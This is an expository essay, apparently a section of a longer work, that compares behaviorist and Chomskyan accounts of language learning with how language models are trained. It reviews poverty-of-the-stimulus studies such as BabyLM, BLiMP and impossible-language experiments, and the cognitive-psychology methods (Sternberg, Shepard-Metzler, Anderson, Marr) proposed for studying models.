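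A recent survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses the term in another new sense. It applies "verbal reinforcement learning" to any method in which an agent receives feedback in ordinary language and uses it to improve. The feedback may come from a person, another program or the agent itself. Suppose a coding agent submits a program and receives the comment "This crashes when the list is empty." The agent adds a check for empty lists and tries again. The comment explained what was wrong with the agent's earlier behavior rather than strengthening that behavior, and it helped only because the agent could use the explanation. If the comment exists only in the prompt, the model's weights don't change, and a new conversation without the comment starts from the same place as before.

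This is instruction, which Chomsky discussed in the review. He wrote that psychologists had learned a good deal about conditioning but very little about how people learn from being told things, and that calling instruction "conditioning" therefore explained nothing. The new name is harmless as a label, since the survey defines it, but it would mislead someone who used findings about rewards, from rats or from ordinary reinforcement learning, to predict how an agent will respond to criticism.

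### Do language models vindicate Skinner?

*Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner’s Approach to Language?*, a 2025 preprint, argues that the conversational skill of these models undermines Chomsky's position by showing that language can be learned from experience and that reinforcement plays a crucial role in learning it.

The first point is a serious problem for Chomsky's 1967 claim about empiricist theories in general. It is much less of a problem for the 1959 review, which left open how much children learn, and it doesn't favor Skinner over anyone else who thinks language is learned. Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that the models undermine virtually every strong claim that language is innate. He also argues that they contain representations of grammatical structure and meaning. Skinner tried to explain speech without any such representations,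 so a reader could accept both of Piantadosi's claims and still reject *Verbal Behavior*.

Whether the claim about reinforcement holds depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text that somebody else wrote and produces none of its own. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat", and before the last word the model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5 and "mat" 0.2. The training program pushes "mat" up in proportion to its shortfall, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and pushes "sofa" down in proportion to 0.5.

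With reinforcement learning, the model would have to choose a word itself. Half the time it would choose "sofa" and receive a low score, which wouldn't show which word was right. If it never chose "mat", no reward could strengthen that choice. In Skinner's theory, too, an animal must do something before a consequence can reinforce it, which is why trainers begin by rewarding rough approximations of the behavior they want. Pretraining, by contrast, can make a word more likely even if the model would almost never have produced it.

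Pretraining is better described as learning by observation than as reinforcement, and Chomsky had listed observation and imitation among the ways children learn. Mathematically, one can write pretraining as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model's "response" is always the word in the text and the reward is always 1, and the changes to the weights come out the same. But that response belongs to the person who wrote the sentence. Calling this reinforcement of the model's verbal behavior uses the word as loosely as Skinner did when he said that writers were reinforced by readers who were not yet born.

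Models also learn most of their language in pretraining. *Brain-AI convergence* notes that OpenAI's GPT models, especially from GPT-2 onward, learned to generate coherent sentences through extensive training on next-word prediction. GPT-2 had no reinforcement-learning stage. The preprint's claim is therefore wrong about how these models first acquire language, though it has some merit for later training, which does reward answers the model itself has produced. This is close to what Skinner described, and it has a large effect on how a model uses the language it has already learned, including how it works through a problem.

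*Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory* (2026), from the blogs of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), draws heavily on this resemblance. Some developers reward a model for the steps of its reasoning as well as for its final answer. ABAI compares this with human problem solving, where it says the result of each step reinforces that step and prompts the next. For the model in training, the reinforcement is literal, because a program scores each step. After training, an earlier step can still prompt a later one, but it doesn't strengthen anything. When a person thinks silently, nobody has identified the reinforcer except by noting that the person kept thinking, and Chomsky objected to identifying reinforcers this way.

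Skinner has a better claim to some credit for his account of intraverbals, which are verbal responses to other words. In *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat compares how language models handle meaning with the behaviorist view that a word's meaning lies in the conditions under which people use it. For a model trained only on text, those conditions are all other words, so everything it says is an intraverbal. Chomsky granted that practice might teach a student to say "Paris" in reply to "capital of France", but he denied that it could explain a sensible answer to a question the student had never heard, such as "What is the seat of the French government?" Language models answer such questions easily, so training on words alone can achieve much more than he expected.

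Chomsky would have said that calling this "generalization" only gives it a new name, and with people that was hard to dispute. With models, researchers have begun to find out what happens between prompt and answer. Anthropic researchers, for example, replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude. Skinner might have called "spider" a silent response that prompted the next one, but he would then have had to look for it inside the speaker, which he had said was unnecessary.

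## Can grammar be learned from the words children hear, and do language models settle it?

Even if Skinner was wrong about speech, children could still learn grammar entirely from what they hear. Chomsky developed his best-known argument against that possibility after his 1959 review, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and by 1980 he was calling it the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. It applies to any learner without the right built-in bias, whether it forms habits through reinforcement, counts words or adjusts the weights of a neural network. Language models have weakened the argument, because they learn a great deal of grammar that nobody built into them. But no model has yet learned English grammar as well as a five-year-old from as few words as a five-year-old has heard.

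### The argument in steps

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, set the argument out in five steps. In plainer words:

1. A child has to find the right grammar for her language among many possible ones.
2. What she hears is limited and sometimes misleading, and it fits several of these grammars.
3. Children reliably find the right grammar anyway.
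4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do so from that evidence.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

Every learner needs a bias. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, compare the child's problem to drawing a line through points on a graph. A straight line and a wildly curving one can pass through the same points, so a preference for the straight one must come from the learner. Machine-learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias. The dispute is over whether a child's bias has to be about grammar. Step 4 is the weak step because it rests only on nobody having found a general-purpose learner that could learn grammar from the words children hear, and a language model might be one.

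Versions of the argument differ on what is wrong with the evidence. In the missing-evidence version, children almost never hear the sentences that would decide between two grammars. In the no-correction version, nobody tells children which sentences are ungrammatical, so a child whose grammar allows too much may never find out. In the too-little-data version, the evidence exists but children don't hear enough language to use it. A model that learned grammar from a trillion words would count against the no-correction version but not the too-little-data version.

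### Two rules for asking a question

The standard example is the yes/no question. English speakers turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" A child could do this with a simple rule, moving the first "is" to the front, or with a structural rule, moving the "is" that belongs to the main clause. For most of the questions she hears, both rules give the same result. They differ when the subject contains its own "is", as in "The man who is tall is happy." The simple rule produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", while the structural rule produces "Is the man who is tall happy?"

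In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had children between three and six ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions like this. The children made many mistakes, such as saying "is" twice, but none made the mistake that the simple rule predicts.

That doesn't prove they were using the structural rule. Children hardly ever hear the sequence "who tall," and they may have avoided it for that reason alone. In 2005 Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen showed that a program that counts short sequences of words usually picks the correct question. Three years later, Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues found that this success did not extend to other kinds of question.

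### What Gold proved

A mathematical proof seems to support the no-correction version. In 1967 E. Mark Gold imagined a learner that hears grammatical sentences one at a time and guesses the language after each. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes that guess.

Suppose the only word is "ha". In one possible language, a sentence can contain any number of ha's. Each of the others has a maximum length, such as seven. To learn the unlimited language, a learner has to settle on it after hearing a finite number of sentences. Say the longest had seven ha's. If the language were actually the seven-ha one, the same learner could have heard the same sentences and would still have guessed the unlimited language. Every later sentence would also fit that guess, so the learner would never discover the mistake. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every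 language in a collection that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

Gold also showed that the problem largely disappears if someone tells the learner which sentences are ungrammatical. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents tend to correct their children's false statements but not their bad grammar, which made Gold's result seem directly relevant to children.

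But his assumptions are strict. The learner has to identify the language exactly, even if the sentences arrive in the least helpful order possible, and it can't conclude anything from what it doesn't hear. In real speech, though, each kind of sentence occurs with a fairly stable frequency. If eight-ha sentences were allowed and made up 1 percent of speech, the chance of hearing a thousand sentences without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A learner that noticed their absence could reasonably conclude that they were forbidden. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner that uses frequencies in this way can identify a large class of grammars from examples alone.

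Gold's theorem shows that a learner needs either a restriction on the languages it considers or more information than Gold allowed. It gives no reason to think that the restriction is specific to grammar.

### Counting the deciding sentences

Chomsky had said that a person might go through much or all of life without hearing a sentence that shows which of the two question rules is correct. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz looked for such sentences. They found them easily in the *Wall Street Journal* ("Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?") and found a few in recordings of adults talking to small children. They concluded that nobody had shown that children lack the evidence they need, either for the question rule or in three other standard examples.

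Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that the evidence also has to be common enough to learn from. They estimated that the deciding sentences make up less than 0.1 percent of what adults say to children. English-speaking children learn that a sentence needs a subject at about the same age, and they estimated that the sentences that teach this make up about 1.2 percent of the total.

A tiny percentage of the sentences a child hears can still be a large number. If she hears 30 million words by the age of five, in sentences that average five words, she hears 6 million sentences, and 0.05 percent of those is 3,000. Counting examples could not end the dispute, because whether 3,000 are enough depends on how the learner uses them.

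### Training on a child's amount of text

Researchers can choose how much text a language model gets and then test what it has learned. Yang and colleagues collect three estimates of what children hear by the age of five. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport estimate that a large language model is trained on 30 trillion words, about a million times as many as a child who has heard 30 million.

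| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child by age five (three estimates) | 15–55 million, 10–35 million, 6–60 million |
| BabyLM model, small track | up to 10 million |
| BabyLM model, main track | up to 100 million |
| Large language model | about 30 trillion |

BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train the best model within those limits. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for this year's round, keeps the 100-million-word limit and adds a multilingual track.

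The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model in its review scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and their pooled answers score 96 percent.

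That model, GPT-BERT, dates from 2024, and later rounds have not clearly improved on it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers entered versions of it as baselines. In the main track, the best of these averaged 63.0 on a set of language tasks, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the top scores on this year's multilingual leaderboard as of May 6: 80.75 percent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese, each on a test written for that language.

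These models had advantages that children lack. They went through the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears a sentence once. Since 2025 the organizers have limited models to the equivalent of ten passes, which still lets a model in the main track process a billion words. GPT-BERT faced no such limit in 2024, and Bazin and colleagues counted only about 19 percent of its training text as transcribed speech.

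The kind of text seems to matter little. Small models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues take this as evidence that models and children learn differently. The evidence is weak, because they also cite research on the Tsimane, a people in Bolivia whose adults rarely address small children directly. That research suggests that children may not need speech addressed to them either.

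### The disputed constructions

BLiMP mostly tests constructions that turn up in any large body of text, whereas Chomsky's argument is about rare ones. Yang and colleagues therefore built a test of four constructions that linguists have often used to make the argument. One is the yes/no question. The others are:

- **Islands.** "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is a good question, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. A question word (the filler) can usually stand for something missing later in the sentence (the gap). Linguists call a phrase that can't contain such a gap an island.
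- **Reflexives.** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word has to refer to the girl. It can't be "himself", even though a boy is mentioned.
- ***Wanna*.** "Who do you want to laugh?" can't become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained small models with the same design as GPT-2 on a mixture that was about three-quarters transcribed speech, after removing every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the right rule. They compared these models with a much simpler program that uses at most five words at a time, and with the original GPT-2, which learned from 40 gigabytes of text (roughly 7 billion words).

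| Percent correct | Small model, 10 million words | Small model, 50 million words | Five-word program, 50 million words | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56 | 54 | 57 | 79 |
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 61 | 95 |
| Reflexives | 53 | 65 | 43 | 78 |
| *Wanna* | 78 | 85 | 75 | 44 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the small models learned structural rules from indirect evidence alone. The results for islands and reflexives support this, because the small models did clearly better than the five-word program. The results for questions don't support it, because the small models scored barely above chance and slightly below a program that can't represent a main clause. The *wanna* result is also less impressive than it looks, because a test sentence such as "When do you wanna laugh?" is only five words long, so the five-word program can process the whole sentence.

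When the researchers put the deciding sentences back, the small models still got only 53 to 55 percent of the questions right. They did no better with this evidence than without it, so missing evidence can't explain their poor results. Children of four or five, who have heard a similar amount of language, handle such questions well.

The original GPT-2 is better evidence against the no-correction version. Its training didn't mark which sentences were ungrammatical, yet it got 95 percent of the island items right. Pretraining makes words that don't appear less likely, so the model could learn from what people never say, which Gold's learner could not do. But it needed over 200 times as many words as a child hears in five years. It scored low on *wanna*, probably because the word is rare in writing.

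Small models have done worse on other tests of fillers and gaps. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested models on sentences in which one question word fills two gaps, such as "Which papers did you file without reading?" Models trained on about 10 million words from recordings of children's conversations scored barely above chance. A 2025 study with stricter scoring found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words had not learned two of the three kinds of island in Yang and colleagues' test.

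If children succeed because they have an innate sense of sentence structure, giving a model something similar ought to help. Yang and colleagues tested this by training models on 10 million words. They trained one model on nested brackets before any English, and pushed another to follow the grammatical links between words. They restricted a third at first to attending mainly to recent words, to imitate a young child's short memory. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four disputed constructions. This is weak evidence against the idea that the models lack only a preference for nested structure, though someone may find a better way to build it in.

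### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky's theory of innate grammar also predicts that there are languages children could not learn in the normal way. In 2023 he and two colleagues wrote that language models learn such impossible languages "with equal facility", and took this as evidence that the models are no guide to human language.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training models with the GPT-2 design on English and on altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words of each sentence by a fixed procedure. Another placed a marker for verb agreement exactly four tokens after the verb, so a speaker would have to count. The models learned ordinary English faster than any of the altered versions. Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the study, think that the models, like people, rely more readily on nearby clues. In human languages, words that help predict each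 other tend to be close together, and many of the alterations separate them.

Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell object in their commentary *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the languages that models have trouble learning are just more complex or more random. Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that the study never compared a counting rule with a rule based on phrases, the contrast that matters most to linguists. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the study's ranking of impossible languages arbitrary because the ranking isn't based on a measure of how far each language departs from human grammar.

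The most damaging follow-up is *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), which applied the method to languages other than English. A language and its altered versions were similarly hard to learn, and the models often did better on an altered version. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found much lower prediction error for natural language than for two altered versions (0.83 against 1.63 and 1.81), but it used only one training run for each, so it adds little evidence.

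"With equal facility" was too strong, since models have trouble learning some very unnatural versions of English. But the patterns that are hard for models to learn don't match the ones that are absent from human languages.

It isn't clear that people would pass the same test. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian, although other researchers stress that different parts of the brain were involved. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025), by Kallini and Christopher Potts, proposes finding out which alterations a model has trouble learning and what this reveals about its biases. Futrell and Mahowald prefer this approach.

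### Do the models refute Chomsky?

Piantadosi's claim that language models refute Chomsky's approach drew replies almost at once. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz answered in 2023 that the central mystery is how children learn from so little, and that models trained on far more text do nothing to solve it. They compared learning about the mind from a language model to learning how birds fly from an airplane. Katzir replied that the models still misjudge sentences that speakers find easy, and that they fail to distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones.

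The point about quantity is the strongest of these, and the BabyLM results support it so far. Bazin and colleagues reach the same conclusion, finding that the models have neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. The problem of models confusing unlikely sentences with ungrammatical ones is less serious, because researchers can compare sentences that differ in a single word, as BLiMP does.

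Futrell and Mahowald take a position between the two sides. They agree with Chomsky that learning needs a bias, and they think linguists' descriptions of sentence structure are real and useful. But they reject his account of where the bias comes from. Linguists and statisticians used to assume that a learner could generalize well only if it could not consider most hypotheses. Very large neural networks can represent almost anything, including a plain copy of their training data, yet they generalize well. Training seems to steer them toward simple solutions without ruling out the others. A child's bias might likewise be a mild preference, and part of it might have nothing to do with language.

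The journal published 25 commentaries with the article. Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language and wishes these models could be uninvented, thinks they prove that a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories, regardless of how much text they needed. He is right if the claim is that no such learner could exist. But the claim that children hear too little language to learn grammar this way depends entirely on the amount.

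Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues complained that most of the evidence comes from English. They tested a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic, which children seem to master after hearing at most 20 million words. Native speakers accepted 99 percent of the correct sentences and 0.3 percent of the incorrect ones. The best model of 2024 was right 57 percent of the time, although its developers could draw on an Icelandic collection of some 2.6 billion words. Newer models may do better, but we shouldn't assume from a model's success in English that it can learn the grammar of any language.

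Heinz and Jonathan Rawski called the middle position an illusion. They argued that a network's "soft" preferences depend on hard limits its designers chose, and that a supposedly general bias is just another kind of specific one. Futrell and Mahowald replied that if the words are used this way, every learner is specific and the distinction is empty. Futrell and Mahowald seem right about the words, since a bias can depend on a network's design without being about grammar, but Heinz and Rawski are right that no network is neutral.

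### What a successful model would show

Suppose next year's BabyLM winner masters every disputed construction from 30 million words of speech, heard once. That would refute the claim that nobody could learn grammar from so little speech without innate knowledge of it, provided that the model had no such knowledge built in. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that when a model has only a realistic amount of text, its built-in biases largely determine what it becomes. These biases come from its architecture, the procedure that adjusts its weights and the weights' starting values. The less text the winner needed, the more its success would be due to its design, and researchers would have to work out whether that design amounted to built-in knowledge of grammar.

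Even then, children might learn grammar differently. Wilcox and Newport note that children who hear inconsistent language often make it more regular, which language models often fail to do. In one well-known case, a deaf boy learned American Sign Language from parents who had learned it late and made many errors, and he came to sign more consistently than they did. A model that reproduced its training text perfectly would keep any inconsistencies in it.

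The failures of today's small models show that a particular kind of network lacks something children have. This could be knowledge of grammar, a better general learning method, or contact with the world that people are talking about, so the failures don't prove that grammar is innate. Sight, at least, can't be essential, because blind children learn to speak too.

A successful model wouldn't restore Skinner's account either, since pretraining involves no reinforcement in his sense. Both the structural rule and the simple one fit nearly all of its training text, so researchers would have to describe the learner's biases, which Skinner had hoped to leave out, to explain why the model learned the structural one.

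## How did cognitive psychologists learn about processes they could not see?

Cognitive psychologists proposed a hidden process, worked out how it would affect people's speed and mistakes, and ran experiments to see whether people behaved that way. In this way, between about 1950 and 1980, they learned a good deal about planning, attention and memory, almost entirely from the kind of data behaviorists had collected. That is encouraging for anyone who can test a language model but can't see its activations. But different processes can produce the same behavior, and psychologists found this limit hard to overcome.

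### Why a chain of reflexes was not enough

Watson and other behaviorists explained a sequence of actions as a chain of reflexes, in which each movement produces a sensation that triggers the next movement. Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard, attacked this account in 1951. Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues (2007) list his main arguments in *The problem of serial order in behavior*. People can keep moving without sensory feedback. Some sequences, such as a pianist's fast runs, are too quick for the sensation from each movement to trigger the next. Mistakes also show that people prepare later parts of a sequence in advance. Someone who toasts "our queer old dean" instead of "our dear old queen" has started the second word with the opening sound of the fourth.

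The argument from speed counts only against a chain that runs through the senses, because a chain inside the brain could be faster. Lashley's best argument against an internal chain used a sentence he made up, in which the sound "right" occurs six times with six meanings, including those in "millwright", "rite" and "write". If each sound triggered the next, the same sound would always be followed by the same sound. He concluded that a plan for the whole sentence controls the order of its parts. *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning* explains that, on this view, the brain activates the parts before producing them. Later experiments support him. Rosenbaum and colleagues note that people can take longer to begin a longer sequence of movements, which would be odd if they had prepared only the first one.

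### Limits inside the listener

In 1956 George Miller argued that people can hold only about seven items in immediate memory. They can repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five short words. A binary digit carries one bit of information and a word chosen from a thousand carries about ten, so the five words carry about 50 bits and the nine digits only nine. The limit therefore applies to the number of units, which Miller called chunks, rather than the amount of information. People can also make the chunks bigger. Someone who hears 101001110 can split it into 101, 001 and 110 and remember these as 5, 1 and 6. With practice at this kind of recoding, one psychologist learned to repeat about 40 binary digits. How much a person will remember can't be predicted from the stimulus alone, because it depends on how the person groups it.

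Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, played three digits to one of a listener's ears and three different digits to the other at the same time. People who heard 7, 2, 3 on the left and 9, 4, 5 on the right usually repeated all the digits from one ear and then those from the other, and had trouble reporting them in the pairs they arrived in. In 1958 he proposed that a filter selects one stream of sound by its physical features, such as its location or pitch, and that people work out the meaning of only that stream.

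If Broadbent was right, nobody should understand anything said in a voice they are ignoring. But in 1959 Neville Moray found that about a third of listeners noticed their own name in the ignored voice. His listening test showed that Broadbent's version of the filter was wrong, even though nobody had seen a filter. Anne Treisman then suggested that the filter weakens the ignored voice without blocking it, so an important word can still get through.

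### What the computer contributed

Many behaviorists suspected that explaining actions by plans and goals meant imagining a little person in the head who did the planning. The best answer to this objection was a computer program, which could work toward a goal with no such person inside it. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw finished the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

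The program usually worked backward from what it had to prove. If the goal was "if A, then C", it could search its memory for a theorem of the form "if A, then B". Its next goal was then to prove "if B, then C". It also stored the theorems it proved and used them in later proofs.

The Logic Theorist showed that a physical device could have goals, memory and plans, at least in the sense that it had internal states that did these jobs. Rosenbaum and colleagues likewise argue that a plan for movement can resemble a computer program without anybody in the head to write it. But the Logic Theorist didn't show that people reason the way it did. To find out whether they do, Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and compared what they said with the steps of a later program. The steps matched much, but not all, of one student's transcript. A program was also a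 theory that psychologists could run, so they could no longer be vague about what it predicted.

### Timing a search through memory

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students a list of one to six digits. Shortly afterwards he showed them a test digit. They pulled one lever if it had been on the list and another if it hadn't. They were wrong only 1.3 percent of the time, so their scores revealed almost nothing about how they did it, but their reaction times were much more informative. When Sternberg plotted the average time against the length of the list, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

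time in milliseconds = 397 + 38 × number of digits

Sternberg interpreted the slope as the time it takes to compare the test digit with one digit in memory. At 38 milliseconds each, people make about 26 comparisons a second. The 397 milliseconds cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the digit and pulling the lever. The students said they had silently rehearsed the digits, but 26 a second is about four times as fast as anyone can silently say them, so the search must be a process they had not reported.

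He also used the slopes to work out when the search ends. To answer "no" for a list of five digits, a person has to make all five comparisons. To answer "yes", the person could stop at the match. The match might be in any of the five positions, so the person would make (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 5 = 3 comparisons on average.

| Digits in memory | Time on the fitted line (ms) | Comparisons for "no" | Average comparisons for "yes" if the search stops at the match |
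|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 473 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 549 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 625 | 6 | 3.5 |

In the last column, each extra digit adds only half a comparison. If people stopped at the match, the slope for "yes" should therefore have been about half the slope for "no". For lists of two to six digits, the two slopes were nearly equal. Sternberg concluded that the search is exhaustive, meaning it continues to the end of the list even after a match.

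He pointed out that comparing all the digits before checking for a match could save time if checking is slow, even though some comparisons are unnecessary. Suppose, for illustration, that each check takes 100 milliseconds. With six digits, a person who checked after every comparison would need an average of 3.5 × (38 + 100) = 483 milliseconds to find a match, while a person who compared all six and checked once would need 6 × 38 + 100 = 328 milliseconds.

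The experiment used a signal, a lever and a clock, all of which Skinner had in his laboratory. It revealed something about an internal process because Sternberg varied the length of the list and had worked out what results different kinds of search would produce. An average score would have hidden the effect of list length. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) makes a similar complaint about average scores on AI benchmarks.

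### Turning an object in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) gave eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two drawings showed the same object at different angles. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so nobody could tell the two objects apart by spotting a distinctive part.

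When the objects were the same, people took about one second to say so if both drawings had the same orientation, and four to six seconds if they differed by 180 degrees. The time rose linearly with the angle between them, by about one second for every 60 degrees. It rose no faster when the object was rotated in depth, which changes the drawing in a complicated way, than when the drawing was only rotated on the page. People therefore seem to have compared the solid objects rather than the lines on the paper.

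All eight participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they couldn't do so faster than a certain speed. Shepard and Metzler treated these reports with caution, but unlike the reports of imageless thought, they implied a pattern of response times that someone else could check. When participants knew the axis and direction in advance, they were at most 20 percent faster and their times still rose in a straight line, which suggests that the pattern didn't come from the time needed to decide which way to turn the object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the findings fit poorly with the comparison between minds and digital computers, because they suggested that people think partly with analog representations, which change smoothly as the things they stand for do.

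### Losing one ability and keeping another

Psychologists also looked for dissociations, in which something affects one ability but not another. The best-known cases involve brain damage. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could still repeat a short string of digits, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. This suggests that short-term and long-term memory are separate systems.

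A single patient who has lost long-term memory but kept short-term memory is weak evidence that the two are separate, because long-term memory may just be more demanding, so that any damage affects it first. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, K.F., with the opposite problem. He could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal. The two cases together form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty can't explain.

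Even a double dissociation doesn't prove there are two separate systems. In 1995 David Plaut damaged a single neural network that had learned to read words. Some kinds of damage made it worse at reading abstract words than concrete ones, and others did the reverse, although the network had no separate part for either.

### When two processes look the same

Sternberg's straight line suggests that people compare digits one at a time. A parallel search, which makes all the comparisons at once, might also slow down as the list grew, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But Sternberg calculated the most this effect could slow people down, and his students slowed down more.

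His calculation assumed that simultaneous comparisons don't slow each other down. If they instead share a fixed capacity, as programs share a computer's processor, then with four digits each comparison gets a quarter of the capacity and takes four times as long, so all four finish after 4 × 38 = 152 milliseconds. Four comparisons made one after another also take 152 milliseconds. The predicted times for the two kinds of search are the same for every list length, and both give equal slopes for "yes" and "no" if the person waits for all the comparisons to finish.

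*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) argues in its subtitle that the two "can (and should) be distinguished", and it criticizes the weak designs of many studies that claimed to settle the question. A stronger design changes more than one thing. Suppose an experimenter can slow either of two comparisons by 50 milliseconds without affecting the other. If people make the comparisons in turn, slowing both adds 100 milliseconds to the total time. If they make them side by side and wait for both, it adds only about 50. *Parallel versus serial processing and individual differences in high-speed search* (Townsend and Fifić) later returned to memory search and reported differences between individuals. Psychologists still disagree about Sternberg's task, and some think people recognize the digit by how familiar it seems, without making any comparisons.

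Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that this kind of mimicry is a general problem. Psychologists were debating whether mental images are stored as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions. Suppose someone sees a letter R tilted by 60 degrees and has to say whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored R. On the description theory, the mind holds a list of lines, lengths and angles, including a number for the tilt. It lowers that number from 60 to 0 in steps of the same size and compares the list with a stored one. Both theories predict the same answers and response times.

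Anderson argued that gradual change is as arbitrary for a picture as for a number, because a computer can redraw a picture at any angle in a single calculation.

He then proved a general result. Let f be a rule that translates each picture into its own description, so that another rule, f⁻¹, can translate it back. Let T be the process that turns a picture by one step. The description theory can always use the process

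T* = f T f⁻¹

which translates the description back into a picture (f⁻¹), turns the picture (T), and translates the result into a description again (f). After every step, the description still matches the picture, so both theories lead to the same answer. For the times to match as well, the second system has to do all three operations in the time the first takes to do one. Anderson thought there was usually a simpler process, such as lowering a number.

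Behavior can therefore test a representation only together with a process that uses it. Anderson concluded that behavior alone could not show whether images are pictures or descriptions. He thought that opening the brain and watching it work would settle the matter, but that such direct evidence was unlikely. In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) objected that the theorem didn't support such a strong conclusion, because different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance.

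The theorem is much less damaging in practice than it sounds, because several experiments together rule out more than any one of them. Sternberg also had people hold extra digits in mind that had nothing to do with the test, and these did not slow their search. This counts against explaining his line by saying that holding more digits slows people down generally. In 1976 Lynn Cooper told people to start turning a shape in their minds, then showed them a test shape at the angle they should have reached by then. They answered quickly even when this angle was far from where they had started, which is hard to explain unless they passed through the angles in between. The description theory can explain this result, because the number it uses for the angle also passes through the values in between, but a theory that calculates the final position in one step can't. Anderson accepted that evidence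 can refute a theory in this way, and pointed out that the same evidence would refute every equivalent theory.

### Three kinds of question

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves. A cash register, for example, has to add, because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the prices. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses. The register might store numbers in decimal or binary, and each needs its own procedure for carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, such as gears or chips.

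The experiments by Sternberg and by Shepard and Metzler were about algorithms. Anderson's two theories of the tilted R are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Similarly, someone who knows only that Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly knows what it computes, but not whether it carries the 1.

### What replaces reaction time in a language model

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models and recommends the methods of cognitive psychology for studying the algorithmic level. The most useful of those methods, reaction time, doesn't carry over directly. A standard language model passes each word through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, so the delay before a word depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the text. Researchers look at the pattern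 of errors instead.

For example, Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent of the time when it was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder, but 30 is probably more common in text, and the model had learned to predict text. An average score of 57 percent would have hidden this difference. The researchers predicted the errors from the computational level, by asking what training had prepared the model to do.

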